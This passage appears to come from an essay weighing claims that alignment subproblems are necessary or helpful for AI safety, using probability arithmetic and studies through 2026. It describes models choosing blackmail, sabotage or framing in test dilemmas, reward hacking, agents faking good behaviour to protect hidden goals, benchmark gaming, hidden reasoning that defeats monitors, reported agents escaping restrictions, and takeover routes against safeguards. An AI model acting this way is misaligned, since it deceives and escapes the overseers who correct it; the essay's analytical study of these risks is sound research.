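Wentworth offers two pieces of evidence that the bottleneck is robust. First, Wentworth originally wanted AI systems to pursue human values directly and later came to favor "corrigibility", roughly a willingness to accept correction from people, but the research agenda hardly changed. Second, other researchers, including Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, arrived at similar problems from different agendas. Neither is strong evidence. Wentworth personally judged whether the old agenda still suited corrigibility, and researchers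 in a small field read one another's work, so they may converge on a problem because it is fashionable.

*The Plan* (2025) describes natural abstraction as the most robust bottleneck on which "(not-otherwise-doomed) plans get stuck". Wentworth knows of about half a dozen common proposals that don't seem to need a theory of abstraction, but the qualifier in brackets excludes them because he expects them to fail for other reasons. Excluding them is reasonable if they would fail. But anyone who thinks that one of them has a decent chance has found a possible bypass, so the case for necessity depends on the arguments against those proposals as much as on the survey.

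A plan can also remain blocked after researchers remove one bottleneck. Wentworth's work on "natural latents" concerns information that an observer could recover from many separate parts of a system, just as one can estimate a gas's temperature from any small region of it. The work helps identify which quantities belong in a high-level description, but it doesn't yet explain the laws that relate them or how neural networks represent them. A commenter on the 2025 update objects that concepts such as love and humor may depend on the structure of human minds. If so, an AI system might share our concept of energy but not the concepts we most need it to have, and even a complete theory of natural abstraction would not make Wentworth's plan work.

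### What a survey of plans can support

Suppose a researcher surveys five plans for making AI safe and finds that four of them fail unless someone solves subproblem X. Suppose also that if X stays unsolved, AI still has a 0.15 chance of turning out safe, either through the fifth plan or through a path the researcher missed. X is then not strictly necessary, because that would require the chance to be zero.

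The survey may still support a graded claim, such as that Pearl's probability of necessity is high. But that probability depends on how likely safety is once X is solved, and counting plans doesn't measure that. In the first case below, X is the main obstacle to the four plans. In the second, all four also need a solution to another problem, which researchers will probably not solve.

| | X is the main obstacle | Another obstacle remains |
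|---|---|---|
| Chance of safety with X solved | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Chance of safety with X unsolved | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gain from solving X | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Probability of necessity | 67% | 12% |

The last row assumes that solving X never makes a safe world unsafe. Four out of five plans need X in both cases, but the gain is 15 times as large in the first.

The share of plans doesn't determine the 0.15 either. If developers are much more likely to follow the fifth plan than the others, the chance of safety without X could be far higher. If the four plans are small variations on one idea, they should count as little more than one plan. A useful survey therefore weights each plan by how likely people are to try it and how likely it is to work.

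The researcher's numbers may also look consistent with strict necessity when they are not. If there is a 30% chance of solving X in the first case, the overall chance of safety is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.24. This passes the earlier check that safety can't be more likely than a solution, even though X is unsolved in more than 40% of the safe worlds.

### Methods that seem to do without a theory of values

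Someone defending strict necessity must also show that the fifth path is no exception, for example by arguing that it needs the solution after all. Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has used this kind of argument to claim that aligning AI requires a theory of human values.

Without such a theory, we can still find out what people value by observing what they choose, asking them, looking at what they later regret, or trying to work out what they would want after ideal reflection. These methods usually agree in everyday life. Armstrong compares them to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, where air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover or temperature alone is enough to tell the weather. If the town starts to have rainstorms and cold, clear days, the instruments no longer agree.

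Powerful AI could change the world so much, including in ways we would want, such as ending extreme poverty, that people's choices, statements and regrets suggest different values. When these conflict, an AI system would need to decide which to use to infer what people value. Armstrong argues that it can only choose the method that best matches human values if it has an account of what those values are.

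The methods also fail in ordinary situations. In 1919, some Chicago White Sox baseball players were trying to lose, so an observer who assumed they wanted to win would have misread their behavior. People easily allow for such cases, but they can't fully state the rules they use, and they sometimes disagree. Armstrong concludes that patching the methods with inconsistent human judgment is a poor way to give an AI system a safe goal. He also concludes that developers need a better theory of what human values are.

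This doesn't quite follow, because people handle many conflicts between what they say and what they do without a theory of human values, so an AI system that consults people might not need one either. Armstrong sets this option aside because people's feedback won't always be available or reliable. For example, the system may be able to predict that people will approve a plan if asked questions in one order and reject it if asked them in another. Leaving the matter to wiser, idealized versions of ourselves has a similar weakness, since someone must first specify what makes them wiser, and these versions might overlook problems we can see now. These are good reasons to expect a theory to be useful, but they show that one is necessary only if every form of consultation fails in a case that matters.

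Armstrong makes a related argument against first building an AI system that can do any task safely and adding human values later. A standard test case is a powerful system that has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without killing everyone. If its designers tell it to avoid large or dangerous side effects, it needs some information about human values to know which effects count as large. Killing all humans moves far less mass than slightly shifting the orbits of the planets over a billion years, but people care much more about the killing.

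Some alignment researchers accept this argument but consider its conclusion weak. Language models already contain a lot of information about human values, and a safe system may not need to know everything about them. A good personal assistant has no theory of an employer's values but knows enough to ask before doing something irreversible. A safe system might likewise do without such a theory, but it would still need some knowledge of what people want.

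### Concept extrapolation and the word "almost"

Armstrong later focused on a skill instead of a theory. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong defines "concept extrapolation" as extending a concept to a situation in which the assumptions behind it no longer hold. Physicists did this with energy, which took on a different but closely related meaning after the theory of relativity.

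Armstrong illustrates the problem with a set of pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". An AI system rewarded for the "happy" pictures can't determine whether the face or the word matters, and at first it doesn't need to, because the two always match. Once it can change the text, it can earn reward by writing "happy" on sad faces. A system with the skill Armstrong has in mind would detect that its concept could now refer to either the face or the word, and would propose both versions as candidates for its goal.

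Armstrong has described this skill as "necessary and almost sufficient" for aligning AI. The argument for necessity is that training data covers only a limited range of situations and powerful AI will create new ones, so every alignment method has to extend human concepts to those new situations.

The claim that concept extrapolation is necessary is hard to deny, partly because the definition is so broad. Armstrong puts recognizing a car after its color changes on the same continuum as revising the concept of energy. Any AI system that works outside its training data can already extrapolate concepts in the way the car example requires. So a funder could accept that concept extrapolation is necessary and still have no reason to pay for research on it, unless there is evidence that the ability AI systems get from ordinary training will fall short.

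The word "almost" covers several further requirements. Armstrong names one of them, some basic information about human values. In the example with the pictures, something also has to choose between the face and the word. The system then has to be motivated to act on the chosen version, since it could understand what people mean by "happy" without being motivated to make them happy. Developers also have to use the method in time. In Mackie's terms, these requirements are all part of the rest of the package. If the last three each had an independent 80% chance of being met, a perfect solution to concept extrapolation would lead to safety only about half the time.

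Armstrong is more cautious about whether the skill is achievable. No theory establishes whether AI systems can extrapolate human values safely, so Armstrong regards the question as mainly experimental. One hopeful precedent is that people extended the principle that "all men are created equal" until it supported votes for women, which its writers had not intended. Armstrong acknowledges that people have also extrapolated badly.

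### Problems that remain in a much easier task

A third way to argue for necessity is to consider an easier version of the problem, which avoids having to survey plans. If researchers couldn't build a safe AI system even with some of the difficulties removed, they can't build one with all of them present, so they have to solve whatever stopped them in the easier version.

In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares (2015) explains how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this idea to choose its research problems. Soares imagines a computer the size of Jupiter with the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. Computing power is no longer scarce and the complexity of human values no longer matters, but Soares argues that still nobody would know how to write the program.

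The difficulty is easier to see next to a task that unlimited computing power would solve. One such task involves an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. An algorithm could treat every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would discard those that fit the evidence badly, use the rest to predict scores, and give the answers with the highest predicted scores, without having to interpret any of the hypotheses.

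This doesn't work for diamonds, because no box in the world displays the score. The program has to count the diamonds in its own predictions, and keep recognizing them as it learns more physics. If it defines diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, it needs to recognize the same thing after it starts to describe the world in terms of protons, neutrons and electrons. Wentworth and Armstrong arrive at much the same problem by other routes, which suggests the difficulty is real, although the three belong to a community that has discussed it for years.

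Soares supports the method with a historical example. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfectly, and decades later engineers built a program that beat the world champion. The program used ideas from the theoretical solution, though it didn't search every possible game.

The essay's example shows that solving a problem in principle can help, but not that it has to come first. Soares concedes that researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without any formal theory of probability, and claims only that making their systems reliable would have been harder. His claim that the problems are "critical" comes from a separate filter, which keeps only problems that people couldn't safely hand over to a machine without solving them first.

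The argument also has a gap, because making a task simpler can remove something that a solution would have used. The diamond task leaves out people who give feedback and answer questions, and the vast amount of human writing from which language models learn human concepts. A method that depends on these may produce a safe assistant without showing anyone how to program an independent diamond maker. Soares replies in a footnote that rewards from humans won't always be enough to guide systems much more intelligent than humans. That may be true, but it is a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

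Kaj Sotala, commenting on Soares's essay, raises a related objection to assuming unlimited computing power. A computer without limits might replace all its concepts with one complete model of the physical world, and its designers would then have to find diamonds in that model. A real system has limited computing power, so it would switch between rough and detailed models as needed, and would build the detailed ones to serve goals it already had. The models would still have to be linked, but ordinary machine learning research might solve that version of the problem. Soares replies to another commenter that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because a program can always leave it unused. He is correct, but this doesn't answer Sotala's point that imagining unlimited power can lead researchers to look for solutions in the wrong place.

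Soares also limits the argument to AI that people write as new software, rather than emulations of human brains, so some claims of necessity hold only for one way of building AI.

### How many kinds of path there are

A strict necessity claim has to be true of paths that differ much more than two ways of writing a program do. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) sort the ways humanity could survive AI into four "survival stories".

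| Survival story | What keeps humanity alive | Main challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Progress so far, and the money and talent behind it, suggest that AI will keep improving |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI | Those who keep developing AI could gain a great deal, while everyone shares the risk |
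| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | AI systems and people compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity | More powerful systems require more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits |

Humanity survives if any one of the four comes true. Cappelen and colleagues compare them to the slices in the Swiss cheese model of accident prevention, where a disaster happens only if it gets through a hole in every slice.

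No technical alignment problem is necessary for either kind of plateau. Researchers who say that "every safe path" requires their subproblem usually mean every path on which somebody builds very powerful AI, and may also be leaving out oversight. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that, if researchers solve a certain subproblem, the four stories succeed with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, each measured in worlds where the earlier ones have failed. The chance of survival is then

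1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.55.

If the alignment story is impossible without the subproblem, leaving it unsolved raises that story's chance of failure from 0.7 to 1 and lowers the chance of survival to about 0.35. Although the story strictly requires the subproblem, solving it adds only about 0.19 to the chance of survival. If oversight also depends on the subproblem, the chance of survival without it falls to 0.19, and the gain from solving it rises to about 0.36. Showing that a second kind of path needs the subproblem therefore nearly doubles the value of solving it, while another argument that the alignment story needs it would add nothing.

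The alignment story includes paths that many alignment researchers would consider failures. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. AI systems could meet that standard without sharing human values, as long as they were "indifferent", meaning they had no reason to destroy humanity. An indifferent system might care only about obscure mathematics, for example, or leave Earth to explore space.

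Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such indifference would last. Most goals require resources that people also want, and a system may resist human attempts to control it. If some indifferent systems did fly away, companies would build others that were more useful and possibly more dangerous.

Rory Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that conflict doesn't have to end in destruction. Countries also pursue their own goals, seek power and come into conflict with people, but we don't usually infer that they will wipe out humanity. Cappelen and colleagues answer that people may be unable to deter AI systems far more powerful than themselves. They also say that countries do pose a serious risk of extinction over thousands of years, the period they have in mind.

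A strict necessity claim is true only if no path to safety leaves the subproblem unsolved. Even if every objection to AI indifference is sound, they make that path unlikely but don't rule it out. Its remaining probability counts toward the chance of safety without solving the subproblem.

### Do safe AI systems need almost exactly human values?

The best-known dispute over a necessity claim is about how closely an AI system's values must match ours. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that current methods give AI systems many strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes in a critique of the book, they reason that among so many preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended". A system with an open-ended preference could always satisfy it a little better by using more matter and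 energy, including what people need to live.

Carlsmith finds a more general idea behind this argument, that an AI system's motivations have to be exactly right. Human values may be "fragile", meaning that a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong values as hard as it can would create a world that people consider almost worthless. Carlsmith accepts this for systems that directly pursue long-term outcomes without limit, but denies that developers need to build such systems. They could instead build systems that follow instructions safely.

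It matters most that these systems refuse to seize power or resist correction. Carlsmith compares this refusal to a rule against lying. Someone who follows the rule won't tell a lie, even to prevent five later ones. They have to judge whether an action would be a lie, not what the whole future should look like. Carlsmith thinks such motivations can tolerate more error. An image classifier processes pictures differently from people and makes mistakes no person would make, but it can still be reliable enough to use.

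Yudkowsky doesn't claim that exact human values are strictly necessary either. *AGI Ruin* (2022) states that its argument for the difficulty of alignment is not about the "total alignment of superintelligences on exact human values". According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares also agree that corrigible AI is the better goal for now, but expect attempts to build it to fail. Both sides therefore see corrigible AI as a possible way to avoid needing exact human values, but disagree about whether developers can build it.

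The main reason to doubt the bypass is that a capable system may find a way around its own rules. If developers train it not to lie, it may find a way to take power without lying. Suppose a system has 1,000 possible ways to take over, and its motivations rule out 99% of them. Ten are left, and one may be enough. Carlsmith answers that developers can also restrict what the system can do. If security measures independently blocked 99% of the routes, an average of only 0.1 would remain. But this calculation assumes that the two kinds of protection fail independently, and a power-seeking system will look for a route that both have missed.

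Carlsmith also points to experience with current models, which follow instructions fairly well even in situations somewhat different from their training. People who treat a model's strange behavior as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat its good behavior as evidence that alignment is easier. This is fair, but these models have had few chances to take over, so their record is weak evidence of how a system would behave if it could take over. Carlsmith is optimistic mainly about systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make later ones safe, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of alien minds smarter than we are.

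The disagreement is therefore about degree. If one person thinks safe instruction-following has a 5% chance of working without exact human values, and another thinks it has a 50% chance, both must reject strict necessity. But the first can believe that solving the problem of exact values would raise the chance of a good outcome by up to 95 percentage points, and the second by at most 50.

Carlsmith notes that the classic argument for expecting an AI takeover applies about as well to a system with perfect values, since more power would let it do more good. The future might then be excellent, but humans would no longer control it. If the target is "no loss of human control over AI", giving a powerful system exactly the right values could fail to meet that target, and might make failure more likely by persuading people that the system needs no restraints.

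## When does a solution help only in some worlds?

Researchers who cannot show that a solution is necessary or sufficient usually fall back on the claim that it would help if the facts turn out a certain way. This claim is almost too easy to defend, because a single world in which the solution turns disaster into safety makes it true, however improbable that world is. A funder also needs to know which worlds the researcher has in mind, how likely they are, and how much the solution would raise the chance of safety in each. With one group of worlds, the answers give the earlier formula Δ = f × g. With several groups, the gain is

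Δ = w1 × g1 + w2 × g2 + … + wn × gn,

where each w is the probability, or weight, of one group and each g is the gain within it.

### Easy, intermediate and hard worlds

Researchers often group worlds by how hard alignment is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, techniques developers already had in 2023, such as rewarding a model for answers people prefer, are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social upheaval. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so developers must not build one.

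Anthropic expected safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenario, between the easy and hard ones. A solution can't help much in an easy world because there is little risk to remove. If AI has a 97% chance of turning out safe without the solution, the solution can add at most 3 percentage points. In a hard world, too many other things go wrong. If AI has only a 6% chance of turning out safe even with the solution, the solution adds at most 6 points.

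The following invented numbers describe one such solution, with two sets of weights that a funder might give the scenarios.

| Scenario | Safety without the solution | Safety with it | Gain | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Intermediate | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Pessimistic | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

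With the first weights, the gain is

0.3 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.166,

and about 90% of it comes from the intermediate scenario. Now suppose that encouraging results lead the funder to adopt the second weights. The gain becomes

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.1225.

The chance of safety without the solution has risen from 49% to 63%, and the solution is worth about a quarter less. But good news can make a solution more valuable. If the funder had instead moved 0.1 of the weight from the pessimistic scenario to the intermediate one, the gain from the solution would have risen to 0.191.

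Some researchers have changed their minds by much more than this. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so such progress could reduce the risk by at most 8 percentage points. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Dalrymple's estimate doesn't justify that conclusion, since removing even part of an 8% risk of extinction would be extremely valuable.

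The best research to fund also differs between scenarios. Anthropic expected to make progress by improving existing training methods if alignment was moderately easy, and thought understanding models' internal workings might be the most promising approach if it was moderately hard. In the pessimistic scenario, the company's role would be to prove that safety techniques don't work, so that governments and other institutions could stop dangerous systems from being developed.

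A reliable test for hidden misalignment might therefore have gains of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.3 in the three scenarios. The third gain is 0.3 because a failed test could persuade the world to stop. With the first weights, the test is worth 0.163, almost the same as the solution in the table. If a funder's weights were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the test would be worth 0.231 and the other solution 0.147.

### The gain also depends on how society responds

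Carlsmith distinguishes between the problem profile, which nobody chooses, and civilization's competence. To calculate the overall chance of avoiding failure, Carlsmith multiplies the probability of each problem profile by the chance that civilization avoids failure when it faces that profile, then adds up the results. The weights in such a table describe the problem, while the chances of safety within each scenario, and so the gains, also depend on civilization's response.

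Suppose the gain of 0.3 in the intermediate scenario is an average of two cases. The solution adds 0.4 if developers are careful, which has a probability of two-thirds, and 0.1 if they are careless. If the probability that they are careful fell to one-third, the average gain would fall to 0.2 and the total from 0.166 to 0.116. This drop is larger than the one caused by the second set of weights, although alignment is as hard as before.

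Competence also matters in the optimistic scenario. A developer who knows how to align a system may skip the work to stay ahead of a rival, or may reuse methods that worked for the last model and discover too late that the next one needed a simple adjustment. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, has written that the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", Transformer reports. He has also written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Funders who believe this should compare a technical solution with work that makes developers and governments more careful, since either could increase the value of the other.

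### Why good behavior so far is weak evidence

Evidence should change the weights only if it is more likely in some scenarios than in others. To justify moving from the first set of weights to the second, the evidence would have to be more than twice as likely in the optimistic scenario as in either of the others.

The good behavior of today's models probably doesn't meet that standard. Suppose we would see it with probability 0.95 if alignment is easy, 0.9 if it is intermediate and 0.8 if it is very hard. The last figure is high because systems that can't yet outwit people have little to gain by misbehaving. Seeing good behavior would then change weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on the three cases to about 0.32, 0.50 and 0.18. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists.

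Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the company that stress-tests alignment methods, makes a similar argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. The essay uses a scale by Chris Olah, a colleague, that compares the difficulty of aligning AI to that of building the steam engine, running the Apollo program, or settling whether P equals NP, a notoriously hard question in theoretical computer science. If developers only have to train away misbehavior they can easily detect, the problem is at the steam engine level, and Hubinger expects them to solve it. But Hubinger thinks there has been little evidence against the Apollo level.

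One reason is that people can still check what models do. Overseeing systems smarter than their overseers should be much harder, and developers haven't had to do it yet. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode". Leike's *Alignment is not solved* reports that Anthropic's research on overseeing more capable systems focused for much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers, but made little progress on them.

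Hubinger had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three sources of misalignment in early 2024, and reviewed them almost two years later.

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | 1–5%, since much larger models have not shown it |
| Later training brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that were easy to detect |
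| Training on long tasks in the real world produces an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | Still the greatest concern, and hardly tested |

The third danger could arise if a company trained a model to run a business for months at a time. Gathering money and influence would help the model succeed, so training would reward this and might eventually create an agent with long-term goals. Such an agent could behave well in training to protect those goals, and training would then no longer correct them.

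Hubinger lowered the first estimate because it had been tested in practice. Good results on ordinary chatbots should lower the third estimate much less, because those chatbots didn't go through the kind of training that is supposed to cause the problem.

### What the evidence from 2026 changes

The most informative experiments test whether alignment training carries over to situations unlike those in the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model did so in 22% of cases.

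Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a training set almost three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

They then tried examples in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These examples were much less like the test, but they achieved the same result with 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 85 million. The resulting model also did better on a broader alignment audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's "constitution" (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and fictional stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In other runs, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement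 learning.

These results are encouraging because a small amount of training on one kind of conversation improved behavior in a very different setting. They are also evidence against the easiest worlds, where the obvious method would have worked. The details of the training data mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution better, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. This suggests an intermediate world in which careful work gets results.

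But the results don't show whether we are in an intermediate world or a very hard one, because the models were not superhuman and their misbehavior was easy to recognize. Kutasov and colleagues say that it remains to be seen whether the methods will keep working for more capable systems, and that Anthropic's audits can't rule out situations where a model would choose to do something catastrophic.

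The experiments also show how a test can stop being useful evidence. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than later models. A low score after such training is likely in every scenario, so it should hardly change the weight given to each one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises this problem for the whole industry, where it is hard to tell whether companies' training has made models safer or has taught them to game the alignment benchmarks the companies report.

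Two other studies from 2026 suggest that careful work on measurable problems helps. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they had learned from beforehand. This gives developers another way to shape a model's values, but it also shows that examples of good behavior don't fully determine what a model learns. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the best methods that automated researchers found for reducing ten measurable failures beat those of 28 experienced humans, who had up to eight hours each. However, Hubinger mainly worries about failures that nobody can yet measure so easily.

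Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a team's overall judgment rather than the result of one experiment, so it is hard to say how often training fails this way. It fits the finding that the obvious training method worked badly, and suggests that the general problem was still unsolved seven months after the successes of *Teaching Claude Why*.

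Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Hubinger considered earlier cases of misalignment easy to detect partly because the models wrote down their bad intentions. As models write out less of their reasoning, researchers become more likely to see no sign of misalignment even in a hard world, so seeing none is less reassuring.

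Failures have also occurred outside the laboratory. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI began to break out of their restrictions in May 2026, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents are strong evidence against Anthropic's optimistic scenario, in which the techniques of 2023 would largely suffice. They are weaker evidence for a pessimistic scenario, because people discovered the agents and could respond.

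A low level of risk today may also be weak evidence of how hard alignment is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

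Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agree that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, which, if anything, makes the criticisms more credible.

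If the models are safe because they are weak, we would expect low risk in all three scenarios. So the company's rating could be correct and still give a funder almost no reason to change the weights it gives those scenarios.

Suppose a funder decides that the combined evidence from 2026 is half as likely in the optimistic scenario as in either of the others. Weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 would become about 0.18, 0.59 and 0.24, and the gain from the solution in the table would rise from 0.166 to about 0.19. The factor of one-half is a guess, but an increase seems reasonable to expect, because evidence against the easiest worlds makes technical research more valuable as long as most of the weight moves to worlds where research can still succeed.

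### One convenient assumption after another

Many solutions help only if several things are true at once. Suppose a researcher is developing a way to monitor what AI systems write as they reason. The researcher assumes that systems will keep reasoning in readable text, because the monitor won't work otherwise. When a colleague points out that the monitor will miss some bad actions, the researcher also assumes a low-stakes setting, where a few bad actions can't cause a catastrophe. When another asks about competition, the researcher assumes that developers will have time to respond to warnings.

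Each assumption may be a reasonable bet. But if each has a probability of 0.5 and they are independent, all three hold with a probability of only

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

If monitoring adds 0.4 to the chance of safety in those worlds and nothing in the others, the total gain is 0.05. The researcher may never do this multiplication, because the assumptions came up in separate conversations. After a few months of working on the problem, the researcher can easily treat the first assumption as a fact and think the project needs only one more thing to go right.

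The three assumptions may not be independent. Their joint probability could be as high as 0.5 if cautious developers would make all three true, or below 0.125 if one makes another less likely. For example, keeping an AI system's reasoning readable may make it less competitive, so the developers who do this may have the least time to respond to warnings.

Yudkowsky's April 2022 essay *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* warns against acting as if a doubtful plan will work because everybody will die anyway if it doesn't. Yudkowsky argues that someone who does this has stepped out of reality into a more comfortable world. If humanity does survive, Yudkowsky expects the reason to be an opportunity that nobody predicted, which people who have been planning for an imaginary world will be badly placed to take.

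A good reply is that effort belongs where it can change the outcome. If a project makes no difference in the inconvenient worlds, those worlds add nothing to its gain, so its designers can ignore them when working out the details. Carlsmith argues similarly that the goal is to improve civilization's response where the expected value is highest, not to guarantee safety however hard the problem turns out to be. Someone who insisted on safety even if a breakthrough let anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence might end up supporting a highly coercive world government.

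The reply justifies designing a project for the worlds where it can help, but a funder choosing between projects still has to consider how likely those worlds are. Suppose the monitoring project competes with one that depends on a single assumption, also with a probability of 0.5, and adds 0.15 if that assumption is true. A funder who imagines that all the assumptions are true would prefer monitoring, which adds 0.4 in that case, but the other project has the higher expected benefit, at 0.075 against 0.05.

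Ignoring the inconvenient worlds is also a mistake if the project can do harm there. Suppose developers still trust the monitor in the 87.5% of worlds where its assumptions fail, and this lowers the chance of safety there by 0.1. The total gain is then 0.05 − 0.0875, or about −0.04. Some of those worlds would have been safe without the monitor, so the harm can't be dismissed on the grounds that we would be dead anyway.

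A field can make the same mistake all at once if everyone prepares for the same convenient world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its approach, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. Carlsmith opposes focusing on the worst case, but he finds it disturbing how many approaches seem to imply that "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die". A small gain in hard worlds may be easy to achieve if almost nobody has worked on it.

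### What is half a solution worth?

Research often produces a method that works only on some systems or only up to some level of capability. The value of such a partial solution depends on how alignment fails.

Armstrong describes a common view in which alignment is like a dam and the power of AI is like the water rising behind it. On this view, a method that works for today's systems will fail for some more powerful system unless the method is almost perfect. Combining two imperfect methods doesn't help much. Suppose developers give an AI system a goal that captures only part of what people value, and also restrict it to exchanging text with people. A system clever enough to exploit the flaws in its goal can probably persuade someone to release it.

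Armstrong contrasts this with concept extrapolation, which aims to carry a system's goals safely from one situation to the next. An imperfect method may be useful many times there, because what works for one change of situation may also work for later ones. Two imperfect methods may also succeed where neither would alone. Suppose one moral principle holds that a benefit to two beings is worth twice as much as the same benefit to one, and another that a human's happiness is worth ten times a dog's. Neither principle alone can settle whether to favor two humans or 19 dogs, but together they favor the humans by 20 to 19.

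These views imply very different values for the same improvement. Suppose AI will pass through ten stages of increasing power and people must keep it safe through all of them. If a method has an independent 90% chance of working at each stage, its chance of working through all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Improving it to 95% per stage raises the overall chance to about 60%, a gain of 25 percentage points. On the dam view, suppose the method always works up to stage five and always fails after that. Extending it to stage seven gains nothing, because it still fails at stage eight. A funder who considers the two views equally likely should value such partial progress at about half the 25-point gain, or 12.5 points.

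Armstrong claims only that the benefit of imperfect methods differs between the two cases, not that concept extrapolation will succeed. The second view may assume too much independence. If the hardest changes all come at once, when systems become more capable than their overseers, a method that worked at earlier stages may fail then.

Even on the dam view, partial solutions can be valuable if developers stop building more capable systems. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will halt at stage six or seven. A method that works only up to stage five fails in those worlds, while one that works up to stage seven keeps every system they build safe. The better method therefore raises the chance of safety by 20 percentage points. Partial solutions can also give researchers more time to find better ones, which is why Hubinger supports work on controlling misaligned systems. Such control would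 eventually fail against a sufficiently capable system, but until then developers could get useful alignment research even from a model that would sabotage it if it could.

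## Which of the three claims holds for eliciting latent knowledge?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting an AI system to report what it knows. It is a good case for comparing the three claims because Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make a version of each in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) report that introduced the problem. They want a worst-case solution, one that works however training shapes the system's internals.

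### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with sensors and many moving parts. No person knows how to operate them all, so an AI system does. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge some of these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video the model rates highest.

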